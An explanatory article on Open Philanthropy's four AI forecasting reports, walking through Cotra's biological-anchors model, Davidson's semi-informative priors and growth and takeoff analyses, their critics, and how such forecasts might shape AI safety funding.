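# Open Philanthropy's AI forecasting reports and the level of AI safety funding

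## Who produced the reports, and how could a forecast change a budget?

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco and the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Between 2020 and 2023, its own researchers published four long reports on when AI might transform the world and how fast the change would happen once it began. By 2025 it was spending far more on AI safety than it had in 2020. Whether the forecasts helped cause the increase is an open question, and the answer depends on the analysts who wrote them, the managers who asked for them, and the two donors who supplied most of the money.

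### The funder and its donors

GiveWell looks for charities that do an unusual amount of good per dollar, mostly in global health. In late 2011 it partnered with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Their joint project was called GiveWell Labs until August 2014, when it became the Open Philanthropy Project. It shortened its name to Open Philanthropy around December 2019. These dates come from the entry *Open Philanthropy* on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. GiveWell (2017) dates the project's separation from GiveWell to June 2017. The two organizations have since kept separate staff, money and boards, though GiveWell's chief executive still sits on one of Open Philanthropy's boards.

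Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in 2025, after it had begun working with more donors. For most of its history it had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing over $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. Such partnerships were rare in the years of the four reports, though Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency founder, had begun giving about $5 million a year through Open Philanthropy in 2019.

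"Outsourced staff" was close to literally true, because Good Ventures has no employees and relies on Open Philanthropy's people for research and recommendations, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*. Staff who mainly did research typically worked for a nonprofit, and staff who investigated and recommended grants typically worked for a separate company. Tuna chairs the boards of both, and Moskovitz sits on both. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* describes much the same arrangement under the new names. According to Coefficient Giving, once staff settle on a grant, they formally recommend it to an organization that can fund it, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, and that organization makes the award after its own legal checks.

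The staff recommend grants, but the donors decide, and they sometimes refuse. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from a handful of sub-causes that together made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking. It also declined to fund work on the possible moral standing of digital minds, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore, and became open to funding it again only in 2025.

The donors also set the overall rate of giving. Tuna and Moskovitz have committed to spending the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes, and the organisation had helped them give away over $4 billion by late 2025. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, its chief executive, Berger (2025), described Good Ventures as approaching the level of spending that fits this plan. The donors' wealth and ages therefore imply a yearly level of spending even without a forecast about AI.

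Open Philanthropy began working on AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, when few other funders were interested. In 2022 Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* put Open Philanthropy's resources at $20 billion, "probably the majority of money in the field". That figure overstates what AI safety could count on, because much of the money was always meant for other causes, such as malaria nets and farm animal welfare. But it does explain why outsiders cared about an internal forecast, since the opinion of a funder that supplies most of a field's money about when advanced AI will arrive can matter to everyone in the field.

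### What the reports set out to forecast

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the first of the four reports, quantified this in a podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021). The world economy now doubles roughly every 25 years, and transformative AI would make it grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years. Cotra said the definition deliberately leaves out what the software looks like. A funder worried about an upheaval therefore does not need to settle whether a machine has feelings, or whether the work is done by one program or many specialised ones.

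That choice leaves it vague what exactly to forecast. As a proxy, Cotra forecast when someone could afford the computation to train a single model that would produce the upheaval if it were copied and used everywhere. The other reports forecast related outcomes. One concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. Another concerns growth in world output of 30% a year.

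An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which transformative AI arrives. People often quote only a single year, usually the median, which loses most of the information. Cotra's 2020 distribution put about 50% on arrival by 2050 and about 80% on arrival by 2100. A funder who looked only at the median might see a problem for the next generation. But Cotra told Filan that the most important question for Open Philanthropy's decisions was whether there was a convincing case that the probability of arrival within 10 to 20 years was in the tens of percent.

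Takeoff speed, which is separate from the arrival date, is how long AI takes to go from partly useful to able to do nearly all human work, and then beyond it. Two forecasters can agree that transformative AI will arrive in 2045 and still disagree about whether the years just before will look ordinary. A funder can respond with grants as takeoff happens if it lasts a decade, but if it lasts a few months, only grants made beforehand will matter much.

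### The "worldview investigations" programme

The reports came out of a small research programme on "worldviews", Open Philanthropy's term for sets of debatable judgements on which the choice between causes depends. *Worldview Diversification* (2016), by Holden Karnofsky, opens with the example of chickens. Some people think a chicken has essentially no moral weight compared with a human, others think it has at least 1 to 10% as much, and no study will settle the matter. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for years before leaving in April 2024. For AI, the judgement was that transformative AI had a non-trivial chance of arriving by 2036. Karnofsky had argued in 2016 that the chance was at least 10%, and the organisation had been making AI grants with that view in mind.

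In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky described the programme's official purpose. Analysts would identify debatable views that drove the choice of causes, examine the arguments on both sides, and write them up so that outsiders could understand and criticise them. He would count it as a major benefit if Open Philanthropy changed its mind, and equally if people who disagreed changed theirs. Persuasion was therefore a stated aim from the start, along with getting the answer right.

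In the same post, Karnofsky wrote that worldview investigations were "crucial" for deciding how to divide capital between Open Philanthropy's "long-termist" and "near-termist" grants, and how to rank causes within the long-termist side. Long-termist grants were meant to improve the long-run prospects of civilisation, and covered AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. Near-termist grants included those for global health. Karnofsky thought it reasonably likely that more than half of all available capital would go to the long-termist side. The post contains the strongest official statement that the forecasts were meant to influence budgets, and it appeared before any of the four reports.

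The work went slowly because each question drew on several academic fields without falling within any one of them, so an analyst had to learn a good deal about each field and could never become expert in any. The team had planned to look at several questions about AI risk but ended up examining only whether there is a strong case for a reasonable likelihood of transformative AI within a couple of decades. The team was a small part of Open Philanthropy, an organisation of just over 40 people that made 311 grants in 2019, and it gained one new analyst that year, Tom Davidson.

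Cotra had joined in 2016 after studying computer science at Berkeley, as she mentioned in a question-and-answer session in early 2021 (Cotra, in *AMA*). Davidson held a master's degree in physics and philosophy from Oxford and had been a data scientist at a startup, according to Lawfare's *Tom Davidson*, a contributor's biography. Their four reports are these:

- Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, using the human brain and evolution as yardsticks, and when someone could afford it. She posted the draft in September 2020.
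- Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, set aside the details of AI and asked what the record of other ambitious research efforts suggests about the date of artificial general intelligence. It appeared on 25 March 2021.
- Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether economic history and growth theory leave room for 30% annual growth this century. It appeared in June 2021.
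- Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, estimated how long AI would need to get from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. He shared the draft in January 2023.

Colleagues produced three companion works. Joe Carlsmith wrote reports on the computing power of the human brain and on whether AI systems might seek power over people, and David Roodman modeled economic growth over the last 12,000 years.

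Open Philanthropy asked its own senior researcher, as Astral Codex Ten noted, although people sometimes describe such reports as commissioned, which suggests that a funder paid an independent expert. Davidson likewise thanks Karnofsky for "prompting this investigation" into growth. Karnofsky oversaw the organisation's grantmaking on AI at the time, so he both wanted the question answered and was best placed to act on the answer. That makes it easy to imagine the reports influencing grants. However, he had also been defending a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 for years when he chose the question.

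Outsiders influenced the reports. Cotra's project grew out of conversations with two technical advisers, Dario Amodei (now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic) and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, though she stressed that the conclusions were her own. For the growth report, Davidson collected comments or full reviews from economists including Ben Jones, Chad Jones, Dietrich Vollrath and Anton Korinek, and Open Philanthropy published reviews along with his exchanges with sceptical reviewers. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the research group Epoch AI, accompanies the 2023 report, and Epoch's staff coded the model and ran its simulations. The reviewers scrutinised the methods, but the author or Open Philanthropy chose them, and no journal editor could reject a report.

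None of the reports was a decision paper, either. When Cotra posted hers, she asked readers not to pass its key graphics around, because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view" (Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*). Four years later, Open Philanthropy staff introduced a reading list of their AI writings by saying there was no such view, since programme staff often disagreed with one another. An employee's forecast therefore did not commit Open Philanthropy to anything, and could change a budget only if somebody was convinced by it.

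### Four things a report could change

"Influence on funding" runs together several effects, and a report could have one without the others. Arithmetic helps to pull them apart. The money that goes to AI safety in a given year is

AI spending = S × L × R

where S is what the donors give that year to all causes, L is the share of it for long-termist causes, and R is the share of the long-termist money that goes to AI. Take a round $200 million for S, which is about what Open Philanthropy recommended in 2019, and invent the shares: if L and R are both one half, AI gets $50 million. Raise R to three quarters and AI gets $75 million, though the donors have not parted with an extra dollar. Karnofsky's two jobs for the worldview investigations correspond to L and R. S belongs to Tuna and Moskovitz.

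So one thing a report could change is how much of the fortune goes to AI over all the years of giving. Davidson (2021) argues in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a blog post that went with the growth report, that the larger AI's effect on society and the sooner it comes, the stronger the case for working on AI risk. Cotra told Filan that if Open Philanthropy accepted a good case for transformative AI within 10 to 20 years, it would move resources from other existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) towards AI, and from everything else towards existential risks.

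Short timelines are a reason to spend money sooner, even if they don't change the total. A funder can spend $2 billion by giving $100 million a year for 20 years or $400 million a year for five. If transformative AI arrives in year ten, a funder on the slower plan still has half the money unspent, while one on the faster plan spent all of it at least five years earlier. But early money may go to weak projects because the field has too few good ones, and a funder who waits can learn what works. Early in 2021 Cotra was trying to estimate how much risk the "last long-termist dollar" could remove, and a funder needs that kind of estimate to weigh a grant today against one held back for later.

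A report could also change the mix of grants without changing the total. According to Cotra, if transformative AI is perhaps 15 years off, a funder can guess which institutions will build it and roughly what kind of system they will train, so its grants can be "opinionated". If no plausible story put transformative AI less than 30 years away, she said, work with high-school students would look more attractive, as would slow efforts to influence political parties and to teach careful reasoning widely. Open Philanthropy would also talk much less about AI, since the people to reach would be the parents of future AI researchers.

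A report can also make a funder more confident in a decision and help it make the public case, even if no spending changes. A grantmaker might use the report to defend the choice to a doubtful colleague, a new donor or an economist. Cotra described the 10-to-20-year case as relevant to persuasion as well as to decisions, because a funder that thought AI might come soon merely "out of sheer ignorance" could not bring other people on board. An uncharitable reader could call this an after-the-fact rationale, an argument for a decision the funder would have made anyway. That is not always fair, because an analyst who tests a belief her employer already holds, and finds that it survives, has done something useful even if the budget does not change.

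The dispute about the four reports is mainly about the total and pace of spending, because those are what people mean when they ask whether the forecasts raised the level of AI safety funding. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. If AI grants double in a year, the cause could be a decision to give AI more of the fortune, a decision to spend the same amount sooner, or just a rise in the price of Moskovitz's shares.

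Cotra also said in the interview that, before she wrote her report, Open Philanthropy had already been "interim betting on" the case for transformative AI within 10 to 20 years. She added that its priorities would have changed more if she had found no plausible story for arrival within 30 years.

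## How did the two timeline reports reach their numbers?

Cotra's forecast starts from the computing power needed to train a model, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. Davidson's method used much less of the evidence about AI. He estimated about a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2100, while Cotra estimated a nearly 80% chance of transformative AI by then.

### Six guesses at the cost of training

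Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to Cotra's 200-page draft, explains why she focused on computation. Many of the algorithms behind recent AI successes were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to run them at scale. Researchers had also found "scaling laws", regular relationships between the size of a training run and the quality of the resulting model. Computation is also easy to measure, unlike ideas. Training one gigantic model is a brute-force way to build transformative AI. If an easier way exists, someone may get there sooner, so the date for the brute-force route is a soft upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive.

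Nobody knew how much computation would be enough. The only general intelligence available for comparison was the human brain, so Cotra asked how much computation it had taken to "train" one. That depends on what counts as training. A person learns for a few decades, but evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce a brain that could learn that way. Cotra used six answers, the "biological anchors" of the title, to estimate the FLOP a developer would need with 2020 algorithms, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

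| Anchor | Yardstick | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network as computationally heavy as the brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network as heavy as the brain, with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network as in the short-horizon case, with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
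| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%, and Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six figures were far too low. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so even the lifetime anchor implied a training run 100,000 times larger.

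The lifetime and evolution figures come from direct counting. For evolution, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestral creatures were alive at any moment and that the average one computed about as much per second as a nematode worm. For the lifetime anchor, her estimate of the brain's speed gave about 10²⁷ FLOP, which she thought was too low because the things engineers build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. It also implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of the one for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, was already enough for transformative AI, which it plainly was not. She therefore raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP and gave the anchor a weight of only 5%.

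The neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight and take more steps to calculate. Cotra first assumed that the model would use about as much computation as the brain for each "subjective second", meaning the time it takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. For text, that is three or four words. She then estimated how many subjective seconds of data the model would need in training. That number depends on the model's size and its "effective horizon length", the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. For a model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, the horizon may be one sentence. For a model learning to run a company, it might be months of decisions, and the model would need that much data for each improvement. Cotra allowed horizons from one subjective second to a billion, about 32 years, and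 called this the largest source of uncertainty in the model.

### From a FLOP figure to a date

To turn a quantity of computation into a year, Cotra projected three trends. Better algorithms would halve the FLOP needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a ceiling that varied by anchor. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and level off after falling a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country. She took that limit from past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. A developer can afford the model in the first year when

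spending × FLOP per dollar ≥ FLOP required

The medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, starts at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020. The following example uses illustrative round figures. It assumes that the largest training run in 2025 costs $1 billion, that a dollar then buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and that the spending limit is $300 billion. It also assumes that algorithmic efficiency and FLOP per dollar both double every two and a half years, with no ceiling on algorithmic gains.

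| Year | FLOP required | Spending | FLOP per dollar | FLOP affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7.5 × 10³³ | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2035 | 4.7 × 10³² | $32 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 2045 | 2.9 × 10³¹ | $300 billion (at the limit) | 1 × 10²⁰ | 3.1 × 10³¹ |

In 2025 the developer is short by a factor of 19 million. The three trends together shrink this gap by a factor of about 2.5 each year until spending reaches its limit. The gap is about 2,300-fold by 2035 and gone by 2045.

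Cotra treated each anchor as a spread of possible FLOP figures around the median, not as a single number. For every year, she worked out what share of each anchor's spread a developer could afford, multiplied that share by the anchor's weight, and added up the results. In the example, a crude version of this sum for 2045 counts the full weights of the three anchors with lower medians (5% + 15% + 10%) and half the weight of the medium-horizon anchor (15%), for a total of 45%.

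Her full calculation gave probabilities of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to Epoch AI. The exact median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because regulation or an unforeseen bottleneck could cause delays, and too low for later dates, because by then researchers would probably have found routes other than scaling up 2020 methods. She also warned that the specific estimates were "very much in flux" when she released the draft (Cotra).

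Cotra did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020, from soon after GPT-2 came out to just after GPT-3 did. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) put the probability of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. In 2020 she had given roughly 15% by 2036. Her estimate rose because she had lowered her bar for what would count as transformative, thought that training with short horizons might be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected. She also counted regulation, the huge investments required, and the difficulty of turning AI abilities into economic results as reasons for longer timelines.

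### Forecasting from a record of failure

Davidson's report begins with a thought experiment. Someone goes into isolation in 1956, the year a summer workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI. Once a year, this person learns how many researchers are at work, how much computation they use, and whether they have built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson asks what this person should believe in 2021.

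The obvious difficulty is that the field has only ever failed. If the chance of success is successes divided by attempts, it is zero, and no amount of future effort could change that. The mathematician Laplace met a related problem when he asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow after seeing it rise on N days and knowing nothing else. His rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

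chance that the next trial succeeds = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

If each year since 1956 counts as a trial, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, and the chance for 2021 was 1/66. The chance over the sixteen years to the end of 2036 was 20%.

Davidson rejected this result for two reasons. Under Laplace's rule, the Dartmouth researchers would have had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is absurd for a project of that kind. The answer for the early years also depends on the arbitrary choice of a year as one trial. With months as trials, the chance within ten years rises to 99%.

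His solution was to let the forecaster choose how hard the problem looked at the start. After N failures,

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (N + m)

where 1/m is the "first-trial probability", the chance of success in the first year of effort. Laplace's rule is the special case in which m is 2. Open Philanthropy's long summary of the report works through the case of m = 100. The chance for 2021 is 1/164, for 2022 it is 1/165, and so on. The chance that every year through 2036 fails is 163/164 × 164/165 × … × 178/179. Everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels, which leaves 163/179, or 91%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 9%. With m = 300, Davidson's preferred value, the same sum gives 363/379, and the chance falls to 4%.

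So nearly everything depends on the first-trial probability, and Davidson had to get it from somewhere. He looked for groups of past events that AGI might resemble:

- He put most weight on ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. In 1930 physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force, and by 1945 they had built an atomic bomb. Davidson listed eleven such achievements, with a median time to completion of 75 years. He concluded that AGI deserved at least a 5% chance in its first 50 years, which means a first-trial probability of at least 1/1000.
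- He gave some weight to technologies that transformed work and society. He counted only two, the Neolithic and industrial revolutions, and assumed that such events are likelier in years of faster technological progress. That gave a limit of about 1/100.
- He put little weight on a comparison with other exciting technologies now in development, and least of all on one with famous mathematical conjectures.

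This left a range of 1/1000 to 1/100. Davidson called all these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction.

He then changed what counts as a trial. A research field typically grows by 4% a year, so he counted each 4% increase in the number of researchers as one trial. By his preferred measure, the AI field was growing by 11% a year, which made nearly three trials a year and raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. He also defined trials by computation. An OpenAI analysis suggested that 1% more researchers helped about as much as 5% more computation, so he counted each 20% increase in the computation behind the largest AI systems as one trial. That gave a 15% chance of AGI by 2036.

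Finally, he averaged the methods for his central estimate, giving 30% weight each to calendar years, researchers and computation, and 10% to the view that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted the weights according to how well each view fitted the 64 years of failure. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%. The median is therefore after 2100. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives about 11% by 2050 for the same distribution. Linear interpolation between that figure and the 20% for 2100 gives about 13% by 2060.

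Davidson pointed out to a reader an odd side effect of the averaging: a forecaster who starts with a lower probability of early success can end up with a higher probability of AGI by 2036. Suppose a forecaster starts with 20% on "AGI is impossible" and 80% on Laplace's rule. Laplace's rule gives early success such a high probability that 64 failures count heavily against the rule. The forecaster ends up over 90% sure that AGI is impossible, with less than a 2% chance of it by 2036. If the more cautious first-trial probability of 1/100 replaces Laplace's rule, the chance by 2036 is about 6%.

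Davidson's most useful finding is how little those 64 years should lower the forecast. In his framework, the often-cited record of researchers promising human-level AI for decades and not delivering is a good reason not to put its probability by 2036 above about 15%. But that record cannot by itself justify going below 5%. Anyone who wants 1% must either hold that human-level AI should have looked many centuries away in 1956 or rely on other evidence about AI.

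Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, raised several objections in the comments on Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* (2021). He noted that the Dartmouth researchers were wildly optimistic, since they expected a significant advance from ten people in one summer. He also noted that if AGI is ruled out until 2028, Laplace's rule gives only about 10% by 2036, which is well inside Davidson's range. Davidson replied that ruling out the same years cuts his own figure to about 4%. Sempere also suspected that the method counts the same evidence twice. We know AGI is "highly ambitious" because people have failed to build it, so a forecaster who lowers the first-trial probability for that reason and then lowers the estimate again for the failures has used them twice. Davidson answered that automating nearly all labour would have looked ambitious in 1956 too, but he conceded that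 hindsight might have influenced his range, in which case it was too conservative.

A commenter on the forum copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* denied that research has a "first trial" with a definite chance of success. Davidson admitted that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic. He also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades their yearly chances were within a factor of two of his. These tests support the shape of his curve reasonably well, but not his first-trial probability, which remains a judgement call.

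The framework deliberately leaves out how good AI systems are and how fast they are improving, which is its largest gap. Davidson expected that evidence to lower his near-term figures, because the systems of 2021 were so far from AGI. Since then it has mostly supported higher figures. His central case also assumed that spending on the largest training runs would reach $1 billion only in 2036. John Crox, in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), cited an estimate of $400 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and expected developers to train the leading systems of 2027 in data centres costing about $10 billion to build.

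Karnofsky drew on both reports, among others, for his own 2021 forecast. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. These estimates are much closer to Cotra's than to Davidson's.

### The argument over the anchors

Biological anchors drew more criticism than the priors report. Its best-known critic was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had warned about AI for two decades. In late 2021 he published an essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, written partly as an imagined dialogue with Open Philanthropy. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, considered two of the essay's arguments the most persuasive.

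Yudkowsky's more basic argument is that biology gives no guidance. A brain and a computer program use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no evidence about the amount the other needs. His other argument is against Cotra's assumption that better algorithms steadily reduce the FLOP required. Suppose algorithms had become about fifty times more efficient since before deep learning, the method behind modern AI. On Cotra's assumption, researchers should then be able to reproduce any result of 2021 with the old methods and fifty times the computing power. Yudkowsky thought this was obviously false. He argued that new methods make possible what no affordable amount of computation could have done before, and that nobody can predict when they will arrive. He also thought that if the current approach would not produce transformative AI until the 2050s, people would probably find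 a better one sooner. He therefore expected transformative AI earlier than Cotra did.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific complaints he had heard about the method but still found it useful. He thought the anchors set limits on a reasonable forecast, and that nobody should treat the median as a prediction. This is a fair defence of the later end of the distribution, because if brute force would eventually work, the date it becomes affordable is a kind of deadline, whatever else researchers discover. The defence is weaker for the early end, because the model doesn't limit how soon a new method could arrive.

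Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked at OpenAI and later founded the AI Futures Project, thought Cotra's framework was right but her inputs were too pessimistic. He recalls going through her spreadsheet, changing each parameter to the value he believed, and getting a median of around 2030. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, did a similar exercise in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* and found 2025 to 2040 the most likely period. These exercises show that a forecaster can use the model to find exactly where he disagrees with Cotra, but also that the same spreadsheet can yield 2030 or 2050 depending on the inputs, which is roughly what Yudkowsky was complaining about.

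Other critics objected to particular parts. David Roodman, reviewing an early draft in April 2020, objected mainly to the approach he called "ecumenical" (*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*). In *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a reader asked whether the cost of re-running evolution would fall as fast as the cost of training a network, since re-running evolution also requires simulating the environment. One reply was that Cotra's spreadsheet already gives each anchor its own rate of algorithmic progress, and that nobody is likely to get near the evolution anchor.

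The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole model depended on the assumption that Moore's Law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, would continue. He also said briefly that the forecast of algorithmic progress was weak, which turned out to be the more important criticism.

### Which input was most wrong?

Alexander returned to the subject in February 2026 with *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He thought Cotra had been right about most of what her critics attacked. Progress had come mainly from larger training runs, it had been smooth enough to measure, and no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared. But her median of about 2050 no longer seemed plausible to him, because most informed guesses now fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

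He traced the error to the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra's figure amounts to an improvement of about 30% a year. Epoch AI later measured the rate at about 200% a year, so the FLOP needed for a given result fell by two thirds every year. Her forecasts of spending and computing prices were close to what happened. She also left out growth in the length of training runs, which was a smaller omission.

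Cotra wrote in her draft that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, which measured the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, a halving every 16 months. Cotra slowed that rate to a halving every two to three years, reasoning that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody had yet built. Alexander cites later research which found that algorithmic progress is up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, so Cotra should have raised the rate instead of lowering it.

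Suppose that, in the worked example above, the FLOP required fell threefold each year after 2025 and every other figure stayed the same. By 2035 the requirement would be about 1.3 × 10²⁹, and a developer could afford 2 × 10²⁹. This change alone would make the date ten years earlier.

Alexander's account needs two corrections. He wrote that Cotra and Davidson expected "effective compute", the product of more computation and better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. But 3.6 is also his figure for the actual growth of computation alone. Cotra's doubling times imply growth of about 2.5-fold a year, and Crox gives the same number for Davidson's 2023 model, so the forecasts were further off than Alexander says. Alexander also says the corrected growth rates moved the forecast in Davidson's model to 2030. When Crox changed only the growth rates, the forecast moved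 from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from Crox's separate estimate of how much AI research the systems of late 2024 could already automate.

The anchors affected the result less than one might expect from the debate about them. The high and low anchors roughly cancel out, and Scott Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the result. He could not tell whether this was due to good design or luck.

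He did fault the model for overconfidence, because it gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's typical forecast. Hobbhahn had identified the reason in 2022. Cotra entered the rates of algorithmic progress and price decline as single fixed values, so her forecast did not account for uncertainty in either. If she had given them distributions, a formal test would probably have shown that algorithmic progress was one of the most important inputs.

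A later objection concerns Cotra's starting point. To estimate how much computation a model would need with 2020 algorithms, she judged that those algorithms were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter whom Alexander quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, observed that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of AI in 2020, so an analyst working in 2000 would have got about the same number for that year's algorithms. After twenty years of progress at Cotra's assumed rate, that analyst's requirement for 2020 would have been some 250 times lower than hers. Alexander asked his readers whether everyone had missed this.

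## How did the growth and takeoff reports reach theirs?

Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster than it does today. But income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor computers sped this up for long. If economics gave strong reason to expect the same until 2100, her 80% estimate would be wrong. Davidson wrote the growth report to test that objection. In the takeoff report, he used much of the same theory to ask how long the transition would last.

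### Why growth might speed up

Davidson defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. At 30% a year, output would grow nearly fourteenfold in a decade, compared with an increase of about a third at today's 3%.

Growth has sped up before. On the rough figures Davidson uses, the world economy had never grown faster than 0.03% a year by 5000 BCE, or 0.3% by 1750, but by 1900 it was growing at about 3%. The first tenfold rise took some 6,000 years and the second only a few hundred. A simple curve through the data puts another tenfold rise within decades. David Roodman's model of long-run growth gives 2043 as the median date for the first year of explosive growth.

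Davidson did not accept that date, because he thought the mechanism behind the curve had stopped working in about 1880. Before then, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again. Ideas are unusually powerful in this loop because any number of people can use one at once, unlike a plough. Then families in the industrialising countries began to have fewer children as they got richer, so extra output no longer produced extra people, and growth settled at a steady rate. Roodman's model does not include this change, and its median estimate of growth in 2019 was about 7%, roughly double the actual rate.

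AI could restart the loop if it could do a worker's job, because an economy can build machines out of its own output. One standard equation shows why that matters:

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital (machines and buildings) and L is labour. If L stays fixed, doubling K raises output by only 32%, while the cost of replacing worn-out machines doubles. Saving and investing therefore cannot keep growth going for ever. A single jump in A makes the economy larger, but growth then fades until A rises again.

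Now suppose that AI systems can do anything a worker can, and that firms build them as they build lorries. Output can then buy both K and L. Doubling both doubles output, and the equation reduces to

Y = A × K

where K counts machines of both kinds. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output and a fraction δ of its machines wears out each year, then

growth rate = s × A − δ

With illustrative values of 25% for s, 5% for δ and 0.32 for A, the economy grows by 3% a year. Doubling A raises growth to 11%, and quadrupling it raises growth to 27%. Better technology now raises the growth rate itself, and a richer economy can pay for more research, human or automated, which raises A again. So growth keeps accelerating until something outside the equation stops it.

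### Whether ideas run out first

The equation takes for granted that research keeps raising A, and research has been getting less productive. The usual way to write this is

growth rate of A = X / A^(1 − φ)

where X is research effort and φ measures how past discoveries affect the next one. Davidson took his cautious figure for φ from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated about −2 from twentieth-century American data. The exponent is then 3, so each time technology doubles, it takes eight times as much research effort to keep it improving at the same rate. The United States managed roughly steady growth only by employing ever more researchers.

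Davidson replied that the feedback loop could outrun even this. In one of the models he examined, growth accelerates without limit if

c / (1 − c) > 1 − φ

where c is the share of production and research that comes from things output can buy. With φ at −2, the right-hand side is 3. Capital's share is now about 40%, which gives 0.67 on the left, far too little. The share would have to pass 75%. If AI replaced human labour altogether and only land and natural resources, with a share of 10%, stayed fixed, the left-hand side would be 9. Davidson thought that capital's share was unlikely to reach 75% within a couple of decades on current trends, though it could by 2100. He gave the exact threshold little weight, since it disappears in more general models. In those, the question is how easily machines can stand in for workers.

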